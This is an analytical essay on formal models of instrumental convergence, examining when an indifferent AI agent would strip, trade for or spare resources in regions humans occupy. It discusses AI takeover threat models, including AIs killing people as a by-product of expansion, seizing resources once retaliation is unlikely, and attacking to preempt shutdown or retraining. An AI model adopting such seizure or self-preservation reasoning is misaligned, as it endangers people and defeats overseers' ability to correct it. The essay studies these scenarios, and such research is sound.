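The parameter $w$ measures only how much the agent cares about the number of 1s in $h$. Raising $w$ makes the agent work harder to replace 0101 with 1111, which is good for the inhabitants only if they also want 1s.

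A higher weight doesn't guarantee that the agent will burn less of a region. In an example from Benson-Tilsen and Soares, bit $x$ is a 1 in the region with the lowest weight, $z$ is a 0 in the middle one, and $y$ is a 0 in the one with the highest weight. The agent wants to flip $y$ and needs one unit of energy. It burns $z$ rather than $x$, even though it cares more about the region containing $z$, because $x$ is already a 1 and $z$ is a 0.

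They also prove that whenever $h$ has a positive weight, an optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 in $h$. If two remained, the agent could burn one and use the energy to flip the other. From this they conclude that "whatever $A$'s values are, it does not leave region $h$ alone", where $A$ is the agent. This is slightly too strong. If $h$ had started as 1111 in the two-region example, an agent with $w > 1/2$ wouldn't have touched it, because it was already in the state the agent wanted.

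To make the agent leave 0101 alone, we have to change what it values about $h$. Suppose it gets a utility of $c$ if $h$ ends up as exactly 0101, and nothing from $h$ otherwise. Leaving the region alone is then worth $2 + c$. If the agent burns even one bit there, it loses $c$ permanently, so it does best to burn them all and get 4. It therefore leaves $h$ alone if $c > 2$ and burns every bit if $c < 2$. The bound in Theorem 3 is exact for this agent.

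Even this utility function protects only the state of the region, which isn't the same as leaving its inhabitants alone. The difference doesn't matter in the Bit Universe, where nothing changes unless the agent changes it. But if the caretaker from earlier valued the neighbour's woodpile staying exactly as it was on 1 January, it would have a reason to stop the neighbour from burning his own logs. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) lists "interference" among the bad incentives that can be created by a poor choice of baseline, the state against which a designer measures the agent's effects. A better baseline for the caretaker would be the state the woodpile would have been in if the caretaker had done nothing.

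### The added premises about human preferences

Benson-Tilsen and Soares then suppose that humans live in $h$. They argue that the agent is unlikely to satisfy human preferences because it pushes the universe to an extreme, and because those preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

Only the claim about extremes comes from the Bit Universe. The other two are premises, which the paper supports by citing earlier work by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thorstad points out that these premises largely go beyond the paper's results.

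The conclusion depends heavily on these premises. If the people in $h$ want as many 1s as possible, an agent with $w > 1$ gives them a perfect outcome. If they only want to keep the two 1s they have, any $w$ above 1/2 is enough. If they want 0101, they lose in all three regimes.

Later work gives some support to the idea that an agent whose values only partly match ours could do a lot of damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends up at its minimum, much like the bits in $h$ when $w = 0$.

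Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this isn't necessarily bad for the person. To guarantee an arbitrarily large loss, they assume that a missing attribute can fall far enough. They also assume that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the person's utility stays above any given level. The second assumption rules out cases where gains in other attributes make up for an endless fall in the missing one.

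An agent can also value everything we value and still produce outcomes that are bad for us. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that value all the same attributes as humans but trade them off differently. In the two-region example, suppose people value 1s in both regions, but value those in $h$ ten times as much. Their best outcome is 1111 in $h$ and a single 1 in $a$, which is worth 41 to them. An agent with $w = 0.1$ also values 1s in both regions, but it strips $h$ and leaves people with an outcome worth only 4 to them.

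Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible outcomes are bounded, this kind of mismatch can push human value down to a given level exactly when some Pareto-optimal outcome is that bad for humans. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no attribute can be increased without reducing another. They stress that they have shown only that such agents exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) bears more directly on how complicated human preferences are. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a stand-in for the true goal causes a catastrophe unless the stand-in takes an astronomical amount of information to specify. With tight enough limits on the agent's capabilities, a stand-in that takes much less information to specify can improve on the present.

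Whether an AI's preferences would be independent of ours is a separate question, which depends on how it acquires them. In his later paper, Thorstad argues that language models already show a good understanding of human morality, so we can't assume that a more capable system's goals would be far from ours.

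## What the model assumes about how regions interact

In the Bit Universe, a unit of energy from $h$ arrives in $a$ whole and at once. The agent pays nothing to carry or store it, and burning a bit in one region never disturbs a bit in another. The regional model as a whole has the same conveniences. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that independent regions are "not entirely realistic", since real physics has no built-in boundaries. Their proofs use six assumptions of this kind:

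| Assumption | Where the proofs use it |
|---|---|
| Resources move between regions without loss | Whatever the agent gains in region $i$ is available everywhere else at the next step |
| The agent can act in every region at once | Adding a cheap lunch takes no action away from any other region |
| Unused resources never hurt | A strategy that works with a small pool also works with a larger one |
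| Utility adds across regions | The value of a gain elsewhere doesn't depend on the state of region $i$ |
| The agent stands outside the world it acts on | Stripping a region never damages the agent |
| Regions affect one another only through the pool | Acting in region $i$ leaves the other regions' states as they were |

The theorems describe only worlds where all six assumptions hold, so an assumption that fails in the real world doesn't refute them, but its failure can change what an indifferent agent does.

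### The cost of getting a resource home

The model accounts for the resources used in extraction but not for distance. Once a log is in the pool, the agent can burn it anywhere at the next step. To add distance, we could treat a log in Norway and a log at the caretaker's door as different resources, with shipping as an action that uses fuel to turn the first into the second.

Even a moderate cost can remove the incentive. In the two-region example, $a$ contains 0000, $h$ contains 0101, and the agent gives $h$ no weight. It gets a utility of 4 if extraction is free and 2 if it can't use $h$. Now suppose that burning a bit in $h$ uses up $c$ units of energy. The agent can hold fractions of a unit but still has to flip whole bits. Stripping $h$ then yields $4(1-c)$ units net. To burn $k$ of the bits in $a$ and flip the other $4-k$, the agent needs

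$$k + 4(1-c) \geq 4 - k.$$

| Cost per bit burned in $h$ | Fewest bits the agent must burn in $a$ | Best utility |
|---|---|---|
| $c = 0$ | 0 | 4 |
| $0 < c \leq 1/2$ | 1 | 3 |
| $c > 1/2$ | 2 | 2 |

At a cost of 0.5, stripping $h$ yields two units instead of four, and the best result falls from 4 to 3. A cost of 0.01 also lowers the best result to 3, because 3.96 units are not enough for four flips. At costs above 0.5, the agent does no better than it would without $h$.

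If each burn in $h$ uses between 0.5 and 1 unit of energy, it still yields more than it uses, but the total net energy is less than the two units needed to get one more 1 in $a$. Theorem 1 therefore applies and Theorem 2 doesn't, so the agent may strip $h$ but has no reason to. If each burn uses 1 unit or more, it yields no net energy.

The incentive disappears at an extraction cost $c$ as low as 0.5 only because $h$ is so small. If $h$ had $M$ bits, the agent could get an additional 1 whenever $M(1-c) \geq 2$, or $c \leq 1 - 2/M$. With 100 bits, extraction would be worthwhile for any $c$ up to 0.98, so a large region can be worth stripping even when each bit yields only slightly more than it takes to collect.

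### Is the Earth worth stripping?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares took their energy figures for the Earth from Freitas's (2000) *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, which estimates how fast self-replicating nanorobots could consume the biosphere. The figure of $10^8$ joules per square metre is the product of 10 kilograms of living matter per square metre and about $10^7$ joules of recoverable chemical energy per kilogram. For sunlight, Freitas assumes 100 to 400 watts per square metre over an eight-hour day, or about 3 to 12 million joules per square metre each day.

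Both figures are gross amounts of energy, before subtracting the energy needed to collect it. For fuel, the net amount is clearly positive in many places. A wood fire, for example, releases far more energy than it takes to chop the wood, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out how readily humans have gained a surplus from the Earth.

It's less clear that an agent would gain by building machines out of biomass. Freitas assumes that the chemical transformations take about 100 million joules per kilogram. If that means per kilogram of biomass, the work takes ten times the energy the biomass contains. If it means per kilogram of finished machine, the work still takes more than twice what the biomass contains, since only about 23 per cent of living matter is the carbon the machines would need. Either way, the agent would have to bring in energy from elsewhere. It could also get carbon from other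 sources. According to Freitas's figures, the oceans hold about 35 times as much dissolved carbon as all living things contain, and coal reserves hold at least nine times as much.

The case for taking the land is stronger, because plants are poor solar collectors. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* reports that wild plants, crops, forests, plankton and solar panels together account for only about 0.5 per cent of the sunlight absorbed at the surface. A commercial solar panel turns roughly a fifth of the light that hits it into electricity. An agent that wanted electricity and was indifferent to forests would therefore gain by replacing a forest with panels, provided it used them long enough to generate more energy than it took to make them.

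### "There is more energy elsewhere"

All of this is tiny next to the Sun's output of about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts. According to Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, the Earth receives about $1.75 \times 10^{17}$ watts of that, less than half a billionth. At $10^8$ joules per square metre, all the biomass on land holds as much energy as the Sun emits in about 40 microseconds. This helps explain why Tipler thought AIs wouldn't bother with us.

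Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that the agent can have both. Soares makes the same point in *But why would the AI kill us?* about an AI choosing between the Sun and the biosphere, writing that "it can just harvest both".

In the regional model, the agent gets a separate action in every region at every step, so acting in one region never stops it from acting in another. A caretaker that can be in only one place at a time has to choose. Suppose it has five hours of daylight, and can bring home one log an hour from the neighbour's yard or three an hour from a wood two streets away. Each hour in the yard would mean three fewer logs from the wood, so the caretaker spends all five hours in the wood, brings home fifteen logs, and leaves the yard alone even though it doesn't care about the yard.

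We can model this by treating the caretaker's hands as a resource that every action except HALT requires. The best strategy uses the hands in the wood every hour, so no cheap lunch in the yard is compatible with it. The theorems still hold, but they no longer imply that the caretaker will visit the yard.

So Tipler's objection works if the agent's capacity to act is scarce and richer places can absorb all of it. The yard is no longer protected if the wood contains only twelve logs, because the caretaker then has its fifth hour free for the yard. Nor is the yard protected if the caretaker can hire unlimited helpers for less than a log an hour, since it can then send people to both places. An AI that can copy itself and build more machines looks more like the caretaker with helpers.

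A shortage of time can also make the Earth a more attractive target. An AI built here would start out much closer to the Earth's resources than to the asteroid belt, so the local resources would be easier to get when it most needed them. Soares suggests that energy from the biosphere could speed up an AI's thinking or its space probes, which would let it reach galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. The regional model leaves out this time pressure. Its agent chooses how many steps to take and gets utility only from the final state, so arriving late doesn't reduce its utility unless something in the world changes while it waits.

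The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's essay, guessed that killing humans would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thought that keeping the Earth livable would delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also puts the delay at probably less than a month, and the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. These are guesses about technology that nobody has built. If they are roughly right, even a very slight concern for people could outweigh the gain from killing them.

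An agent with limited attention might also never collect a gain that small. Redwood Research notes that people and organizations are bad at pursuing extremely small priorities that differ from everything else they are doing, and gives this as a reason why an AI that cared slightly about people might still fail to save them. But the same limitation could stop an AI that would profit slightly from the biosphere from harvesting it. Which effect matters more depends on what the AI is already doing. Sparing us takes extra effort if its factories are already spreading across the Earth, whereas harvesting the Earth takes extra effort if they are in the asteroid belt.

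### Resources that cost something to keep

In the model, unallocated resources stay in the pool forever, and the pool can hold any amount. The logs in the caretaker's shed, for example, never rot, and the shed never fills up.

Theorem 1 depends more than Theorem 2 on the assumption that idle resources do no harm. The two-night caretaker has no use for a third log, and fetches it in some optimal strategies only because an idle log does no harm. If the log brings woodworm into the shed, fetching it makes the caretaker slightly worse off, so every optimal strategy leaves it in the yard. The three-night caretaker still takes the log if the extra warm night outweighs the damage from the woodworm. Harm from storing resources therefore stops an agent from taking ones it has no use for, but the agent will still take a resource if the benefit is large enough.

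Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, accepts that decay by itself would at most slow an agent's growth, but argues that upkeep matters much more when the agent also has an imperfect picture of the world. An agent has to monitor what it owns, and its monitors break too. In his example, a gas sensor on a distant probe has failed, so the agent plans to extract large amounts of gas from an empty hole. Everything the agent acquires is one more thing that can fail without its noticing, and Neyer concludes that there are probably limits to how far an agent can safely grow.

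That is plausible, but it doesn't tell us how much an agent would take before taking more became too risky. An agent might stop only after it controlled a whole continent.

### When utility doesn't add up

A localized goal automatically satisfies the additivity assumption. The caretaker's utility, for example, is $u(b)$, which has no terms for anything outside the building. More generally, the proofs of Theorems 1 and 2 would still work if the agent's utility were a complicated joint function of all the other regions, as long as the state of region $i$ never affected it.

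Theorem 3 does need additivity, because it deals with an agent that cares a little about region $i$. Suppose additivity fails because the caretaker enjoys each warm night half as much when the neighbour's yard is bare. If it leaves the log in the yard, it gets two warm nights worth 1 each, for a utility of 2. If it takes the log, the yard is bare and it gets three warm nights worth 0.5 each, for a utility of 1.5. So it leaves the log, even though a third warm night would add 1 to its utility if the yard stayed stacked.

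With a non-additive utility function like this, we have to measure the gain with region $i$ in the state that extraction leaves it in. Theorem 3 then holds if that gain exceeds the most utility the agent could lose from a change in region $i$ alone. If utility is additive, we don't have to specify the state of region $i$, because it doesn't affect the gain.

### An agent that depends on the world

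The agent in the model has no body, so it can strip any region and still have all its actions available in the others. If region $i$ contained the power station that ran the agent, stripping that region would end the agent's plans everywhere else.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the separation of agent and environment standard but "ultimately unsatisfactory". They can represent the agent's death by specifying that its actions have no effect once certain regions enter certain states. They can represent extra computing power by letting the agent act more often once it acquires certain resources. They describe both approaches as somewhat ad hoc.

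Neyer thinks a large part of what is wrong with the model is that its agent has no body. A machine in a data centre depends on processors, cooling pumps, network cables and a power plant, and so on the people who make and maintain them. To take resources safely, it has to know where its dependencies end. It gives up some resources it could have used if it draws that boundary too wide, but it may destroy something it needs to survive if the boundary is too narrow. Neyer argues that a cautious agent will therefore support the people around it.

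The replies to Neyer's essay mostly concern how long this dependence would last. Richard Ngo called it a good argument against suddenly killing humans but not against gradually automating away their jobs. Donald Hobson thought a superintelligence could work out that it needed electricity, and would keep the old power plants until it had built something better. He also found it odd that Neyer's agent considered an exact copy of itself too dangerous to make, yet was willing to rely on humans with completely different goals. In his answer to Ngo, Neyer welcomed the idea of an AI that would keep people alive until it could replace them. Neyer, who had worked on data-centre reliability at Google, said it was really hard to get a robot to re-seat an optical cable reliably.

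Dependence protects only what the agent depends on. The caretaker won't take firewood that the man who services its boiler needs to get through the winter, but its dependence on him gives it no reason to spare the neighbour's firewood.

### Waste heat and blocked sunlight

In the model, the agent leaves a region alone if it only ever chooses HALT there. Real regions affect one another, which can either weaken the incentive to extract resources or make the agent more dangerous than the theorems imply.

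It weakens the incentive when the damage reaches the target region. Suppose that each bit burned in $h$ also scrambles one intact bit in $a$. Burning a bit in $h$ then costs the agent as much as burning one in $a$, and the best it can do is 2, just as if it had no access to $h$. In general, if extraction in region $i$ causes damage elsewhere that costs the agent $L$, the last condition of Theorem 2 becomes

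$$U(b) - L > u.$$

The model assumes that the damage doesn't also disrupt the supply of resources, and that null actions in region $i$ have no side effects. A caretaker whose target is a lobby at the bottom of a hill might leave the trees above it standing, even if the timber is cheap, because removing them could cause a landslide that reaches the lobby.

Waste heat is a larger example. Freitas calculates that nanorobots converting the biosphere slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would take around 20 months, and that working faster would warm it more. This heat would give an agent a reason to go slowly if its target region were on Earth, but not if it were on the Moon.

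According to Freitas's *Nanomedicine*, humanity was using about $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ watts in 1998, around one part in 15,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth. After just under fourteen doublings, energy use would equal that sunlight and warm the planet by tens of degrees, though the amount of warming would depend on where the energy came from. Nearly all the sunlight captured on Earth ends up as heat, as Asimov Press points out, but most of it would have warmed the ground anyway. Fusion reactors, or power beamed down from orbit, would add heat that the Earth wouldn't otherwise have received.

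The agent becomes more dangerous when damage from its actions spreads to a region it doesn't care about. Suppose it can't burn anything in $h$, so it burns two bits in $a$ and flips the other two. If each burn in $a$ scrambles a bit in $h$, half of $h$ ends up disordered, even though the agent takes nothing from $h$ and does nothing there except HALT. The theorems can't capture this damage, because HALT is a null action.

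Soares's version of this undermines Tipler's argument even if the AI never touches the Earth, because enclosing the Sun in collectors would freeze the biosphere. Christiano thought industrial by-products wrecking the climate was a more important and more plausible danger. According to Redwood Research's notes, AIs that held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive would probably kill everyone as a by-product of industrial expansion, perhaps by boiling the oceans.

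John Clark Levin objects that people would fight back, so they could die passively and incidentally only if they had lost all their power almost instantly. The objection is fair, but it involves other agents with their own plans, which the regional model does not represent separately.

### Two halves of a universe

If the caretaker's building is upstream of a village, the caretaker can poison the village but can't get anything from it, because the river flows only one way. The caretaker then has no reason to take the village's resources or to keep its water clean. The village is safe from the caretaker only if the caretaker's actions can't affect it at all.

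In Turner's *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*, neither side can affect the other. Turner imagines that you give a highly capable AI a utility function, after which it exists in the right half of the universe and you exist in the left. From then on the halves evolve independently, with no communication between them. You and the AI each have a utility function over the history of the whole universe, which is the sum of a part for each half. If $\pi$ is the AI's policy, its expected utility is

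$$E[U \mid \pi] = E[U_{\text{right}} \mid \pi] + E[U_{\text{left}}].$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$. However the AI values what happens in your half, that value adds the same constant to every policy, so the AI has no reason to kill you or seek power over you.

Isolation alone protects you here, because the AI's goal needn't be any better than before. Turner stresses that alignment is still hard in this universe. If you give the AI an incomplete version of what you want, it will produce a right half that you consider poor or worthless. Training could also leave it with a goal you didn't intend. But it can't kill you, and Turner concludes that the danger from power-seeking depends on the agent's environment as well as its goal.

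A commenter called ofer questioned what this had to do with instrumental convergence, since even an agent alone in its environment can be expected to preserve itself, improve its thinking and technology, and acquire resources. That point is correct, and the regional model gives the same result. If we divide the right half into regions, Theorem 2 applies to any region that the AI is indifferent to and can profitably strip. Turner replied that the example targeted a quicker inference, from instrumental convergence and the existence of humans to the conclusion that the AI finds a way to hurt them. He thinks that inference is usually right but not always.

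Turner also made clear that the two halves were a contrived example, not a proposal. Regions in the regional model are much less isolated than Turner's halves, because a log from any region can end up in any other. Putting an AI on the Moon would raise its extraction costs but would not isolate it.

The argument also assumes that the AI uses something like causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. Some other theories also count what an action implies about the choices of people who predicted it. Turner mentions but sets aside the possibility that an AI using one of these theories would commit itself to minimizing human utility unless the left half turned out as it wanted. It could carry out this threat without leaving its own half, because people in this setup care about both halves.

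The threat makes sense only if the AI cares about the left half. An AI whose goal was localized to the right half would have nothing to gain from people in the left half, since nothing they did could affect the right. It could have a reason to threaten only its designers, over the choices they made before the halves separated.

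## Taking, trading or leaving alone when others hold the resources

The regional model contains only one agent, so it has no place for Levin's objection that people would fight back. The caretaker's neighbour is part of the yard. If the neighbour chases thieves away, that behaviour is part of the yard's transition function, the rule that gives the result of each action the caretaker takes there, as are the effects of mud and weather. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can handle other agents only by assuming that the agent has some general way to predict the results of its actions, whoever lives in the region.

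Resistance fits into this fairly well. If the neighbour puts up a fence, the caretaker needs a ladder as well as a wheelbarrow, which adds to the cost of extraction. Lost future trade fits too, since the state of the yard can include whether the neighbour is still willing to sell.

The model can't represent retaliation. A neighbour who has lost his log can't break a window in the caretaker's building, because the building's next state depends only on its current state and what the caretaker does there. The neighbour can't take logs back from the shed either, because unallocated resources always stay in the pool.

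Bargaining is also hard to represent, because the price the neighbour will accept depends on what he thinks the caretaker would do if he refused. A transition function describes what happens after the caretaker acts, but it doesn't include what the neighbour expects.

The model does allow simple purchases. Buying a log for a coin isn't a cheap lunch, because it uses up the coin, but carrying the log off in a wheelbarrow is. We can therefore use a theft to show that Theorem 2 applies, though a purchase would also satisfy the theorem's conclusion because it too is a non-null action. If the caretaker has a coin it can't use for anything else, it gets its third warm night whether it steals the log or buys it.

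### The argument that trade is useful to almost everyone

Omohundro argued that nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report two arguments that such goals also give the agent a reason to get along with others. Mark Waser (2008) held that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade are also convergent instrumental goals. J. Storrs Hall (2007) expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically in order to gain from trade.

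This argument holds even if the agent cares about no one. A caretaker that is indifferent to its neighbour can still want him alive, well and willing to sell firewood, because he knows where the dry wood is and will deliver it. If it robbed him of a log, he would stop supplying it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent will trade only as long as trade gets it more than force or other means would. They accept that trade may be the easiest way for a machine to get resources from humans, provided the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity. If it is, they expect it to do whatever yields the most resources, with little regard for whether the place remains habitable for people.

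This reply rests on what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. But the argument holds as long as the agent has one action that yields far more than trade and that the people affected can't prevent or punish. An agent could take such an action in one valley even if it couldn't dominate a continent.

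The reply follows from the assumption that the agent picks its best available strategy, and is not itself one of the paper's theorems. Hall and Waser could accept that assumption. They disagree with Benson-Tilsen and Soares about how often force would be the best strategy, and the regional model can't show who is right because it leaves out most of the drawbacks of using force.

### When seizure beats trade

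We can add some of those costs back to the two-region example. Region $a$ contains 0000 and region $h$ contains 0101. The agent wants 1s in $a$ and is indifferent to $h$. This time, people live in $h$ and will sell the agent two units of energy in exchange for something it can provide at no loss to itself, such as a weather forecast.

As before, the agent gets a utility of 2 without $h$ and 4 if it seizes $h$ and burns everything there. With two purchased units, it has to burn only one bit in $a$ and can flip three, for a utility of 3. But suppose that with probability $p$ the people retaliate against a seizure and scramble all of $a$, leaving the agent with 0. Seizure then has an expected utility of $4(1-p)$, so it beats trade when

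$$4(1-p) > 3, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 1/4.$$

If trade were impossible, the agent would choose between seizing the resources and doing without them, and would attack whenever $p < 1/2$. So when $p$ is between 1/4 and 1/2, the agent refrains from attacking only because it can trade with the people. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage has a $p$ of 0 and attacks whether or not trade is possible.

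Resistance can matter as much as retaliation. If the agent used up one of the four units overcoming the inhabitants, the remaining three would give it a utility of only 3, the same as trade. Any risk of retaliation would then make trade better.

The threat of force can also lower the price. Suppose the people charge the agent something worth $c$ to it, so that trade is worth $3-c$. The agent will pay only if trade is at least as good for it as both doing without and seizure, so $c$ can't exceed 1 or $4p-1$. If $p$ is 1/2 or more, the people can charge the full 1. If $p$ is 0.3, they can charge only 0.2, even though the energy is just as useful to the agent as before. If $p$ is below 1/4, the agent will attack even if the people offer it two units for free, and they can prevent this only by handing over all four.

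### What repetition adds

An agent that takes everything in $h$ now can't buy anything there later. To model this, suppose each round is followed by another with probability $\delta$, and each new round gives the agent a fresh region containing 0000 to work on. If the agent leaves the people in $h$ in place, they gather two new units of energy each round and sell them. If it seizes $h$, it gets four units once and none in later rounds. If the seizure provokes retaliation, the agent gets nothing in any round.

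Peaceful trade is worth 3 per round, for an expected total of $3/(1-\delta)$. Seizure in the first round is worth $(1-p)\left(4 + 2\delta/(1-\delta)\right)$. Seizure is therefore better only if

$$p < \frac{1-2\delta}{4-2\delta}.$$

| Chance of another round | Seizure beats trade only if the chance of retaliation is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 6% |
| 0.5 or more | never |

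If the chance of another round is at least 50%, the agent keeps trading even if nobody can retaliate. This case supports Hall and Waser most strongly, because the loss of future trade is enough on its own to make seizure worse than trading.

But this assumes that the energy stops when the people are gone. Suppose instead that the agent can run $h$ itself and collect four units every round. Seizure is then worth $4(1-p)$ per round against 3 for trade, and the threshold stays at 1/4 however long the relationship would have lasted. The comparison therefore depends on whether the agent is trading for something only the people can provide or something it could get from their land without them.

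For seizure to tempt the agent, its actual chance of suffering retaliation must also be below the threshold, and that chance may fall as the agent grows stronger. An agent that faces a $p$ of 0.4 this year and expects a $p$ of 0 next year may trade now and attack later. If the people can foresee this, they have a reason to strike first while they still can.

### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage is economists' well-known answer to the worry that people will have nothing to sell. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of another good to make it than the other party would. Two parties can therefore gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything.

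Suppose that in an hour the caretaker can cut twelve logs or make twelve roof tiles, while the neighbour can cut one log or make three tiles. The caretaker is far better at both, but it gives up one log for each tile it makes, while the neighbour gives up only a third of a log. If the neighbour spends an hour making three tiles and trades them for one and a half logs, he ends up with half a log more than he could have cut himself. The caretaker would have given up three logs to make those tiles, so it saves one and a half logs.

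This argument holds even if the neighbour is bad at making tiles. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use the same principle in *AI Rights for Human Safety* to argue that humans may remain valuable trading partners for AIs long after AIs surpass them at every valuable task.

However, the argument compares trade only with no trade, and assumes that each party keeps its own land, tools and time. Suppose the caretaker could clear the neighbour's yard and get five logs an hour from a tree plantation there. Trade saves it one and a half logs an hour, and would save only two even if it gave the neighbour the least he would accept, so taking the yard is worth more. Comparative advantage guarantees that there are terms on which both would rather trade than work separately, but not that the stronger party would rather trade than evict the weaker one.

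Neyer's essay prompted a similar disagreement. Neyer argued that humans need very few resources as workers, because they run on about 90 watts and repair themselves. Donald Hobson replied that humans also have to eat plants, which capture sunlight about ten times less efficiently than solar panels. On his account, the land that feeds a worker might be worth more to the AI than the worker.

Richard Ngo raised a different problem. An agent that needs human work may not need to pay for it, since many rulers in history got cheap labour by enslaving people. Neyer agreed that this was a risk, but thought an AI could do it only through a single world government, because otherwise people in places it didn't control would keep attacking its hardware. In terms of the two-region example, he expected $p$ to stay high as long as some people remained outside the AI's control.

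### An economy run by strength

In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) work out what happens when taking by force uses up no resources and always succeeds. Their model copies the standard economic model of exchange, with a fixed stock of goods and people who want them, but replaces ownership with a ranking by strength. Anyone can take anything from anyone weaker. An allocation is a jungle equilibrium if nobody wants any goods they are able to take, whether those goods are held by someone weaker or by nobody.

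An equilibrium results when the strongest agent takes the bundle it likes best, the next strongest takes what it likes best from the remainder, and so on down the ranking. Under standard assumptions about preferences, this is the only equilibrium. It is also efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The strongest agent already has its favourite bundle, so any change to that bundle would make it worse off. With that bundle fixed, the second strongest agent has its favourite of what remains, so any change to its bundle would make it worse off too, and so on.

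Economists usually count efficiency in favour of markets. Piccione and Rubinstein aim partly to show that this is a weak argument, since an efficient outcome can leave the weakest with nothing.

Their model also assumes that each agent can consume only so much. Without this limit, they point out, the strongest agent would get everything. In the two-region example, the agent can use at most four units of energy, because $a$ contains only four 0s. If $h$ holds four units, its people are left with none. If it holds ten, they keep six, but only because $a$ is full. An agent with a localized goal that could always use one more unit would take those six as well.

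In a closing comment on production, Piccione notes that the weak face a further danger when the strongest agent has several equally good ways to make what it wants, because it has no reason to prefer the one that leaves more for others. If the agent needs to burn four of the ten bits in $h$, it doesn't care which four, so it might burn the ones that matter most to the inhabitants.

Rubinstein adds that a jungle need not be violent. If everyone knows who is stronger, the weak can hand over their goods without a fight, as the people in $h$ might when $p$ is below 1/4. An agent's peaceful behaviour is therefore weak evidence that others are keeping what they have.

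The jungle model leaves out the resources used up in fighting and the possibility that weaker agents will join forces. Piccione and Rubinstein omit these deliberately, to match the standard exchange model, which leaves out the cost of enforcing property rights. Real situations fall somewhere between the two models, depending partly on the law.

### Can enforceable rights change the payoffs?

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law pushes humans and AIs towards conflict rather than trade. They consider AIs whose goals differ from ours and whose abilities are roughly human, though possibly well above or below that level. The law treats such a system as property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goal has strong reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the state will back the company. An AI that knows this has a reason to act before the company does.

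They model the situation as a game in which each side either attacks, trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignores the other and pursues its own goals. In each cell, the first number is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1000, although they could have had 3000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values.

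Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help much, because it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would be enough. People couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring it as AIs became more capable, and the right would benefit the AI only by making people worse off.

They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. Ordinary sales are prisoner's dilemmas too, since the buyer does best by taking the goods without paying, and the seller by taking the money without delivering. In their example, buyer and seller get 3 each if both keep the deal and 1 each if neither does, but a party that cheats a cooperative partner gets 5. If a court can make the cheating party pay damages, cheating yields only 2, and both sides prefer to keep the deal.

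A contract not to go to war wouldn't work, because the winner would leave no court where the loser could sue. The proposed alternative is for AIs and people to make many small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Each contract is small enough for a court to enforce, and together they make continued trade worth more to each side than anything it could seize now.

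In the two-region example, suppose that without such rights nobody will honour a bargain with the agent, and there is a 20 per cent chance that people will shut it down before it achieves anything. Leaving $h$ alone is then worth $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$, and the agent attacks if $p$ is below 0.6. If enforceable trade also gives people a reason to keep the agent running, peace is worth 3 and the threshold falls to 0.25. Repeated trade can lower it further.

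But the courts protect only the small bargains. The value of future trade deters an all-out attack, and that value depends on the AI still needing people. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that "high-power" systems, which could reliably overpower humanity, may need nothing from us, and they set those systems aside. They agree with Benson-Tilsen and Soares on this point but are more optimistic about how long AIs will remain below that level, partly because of comparative advantage.

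The proposed contracts are meant to let an AI acquire computing power one unit at a time instead of seizing it all at once by force. But an AI that keeps what it earns becomes harder to retaliate against, so successful trade can lower $p$. Salib and Goldstein call these rights "not a panacea" and consider adding legal duties for AIs.

### Experiments with two agents in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, Harris and Suo (2022) studied conflict between agents with unrelated goals by simulating two agents in a maze with 31 open cells. Agent H represents a human, and agent A represents a powerful AI. Both agents move at the same time.

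The experiment uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the behaviour that earns it the most reward. H learns first, while A moves at random, and it learns separately for each of many randomly drawn reward functions, which represent different goals. H then stops learning, and A learns the best response to H's fixed behaviour, with goals drawn independently of H's. A learns second because a powerful AI would presumably learn so much faster than people that their behaviour would seem fixed to it.

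To measure how useful a situation is to an agent whatever its goal, Harris and Suo adapted a quantity called POWER from Turner and colleagues. For a state $s$, which specifies where both agents are,

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, E\big[V(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $R(s)$ is the agent's reward in the current state and $V(s)$ is its total reward from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The average is over the randomly drawn goals. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts when it arrives one step later, so an agent with a high $\gamma$ is far-sighted.

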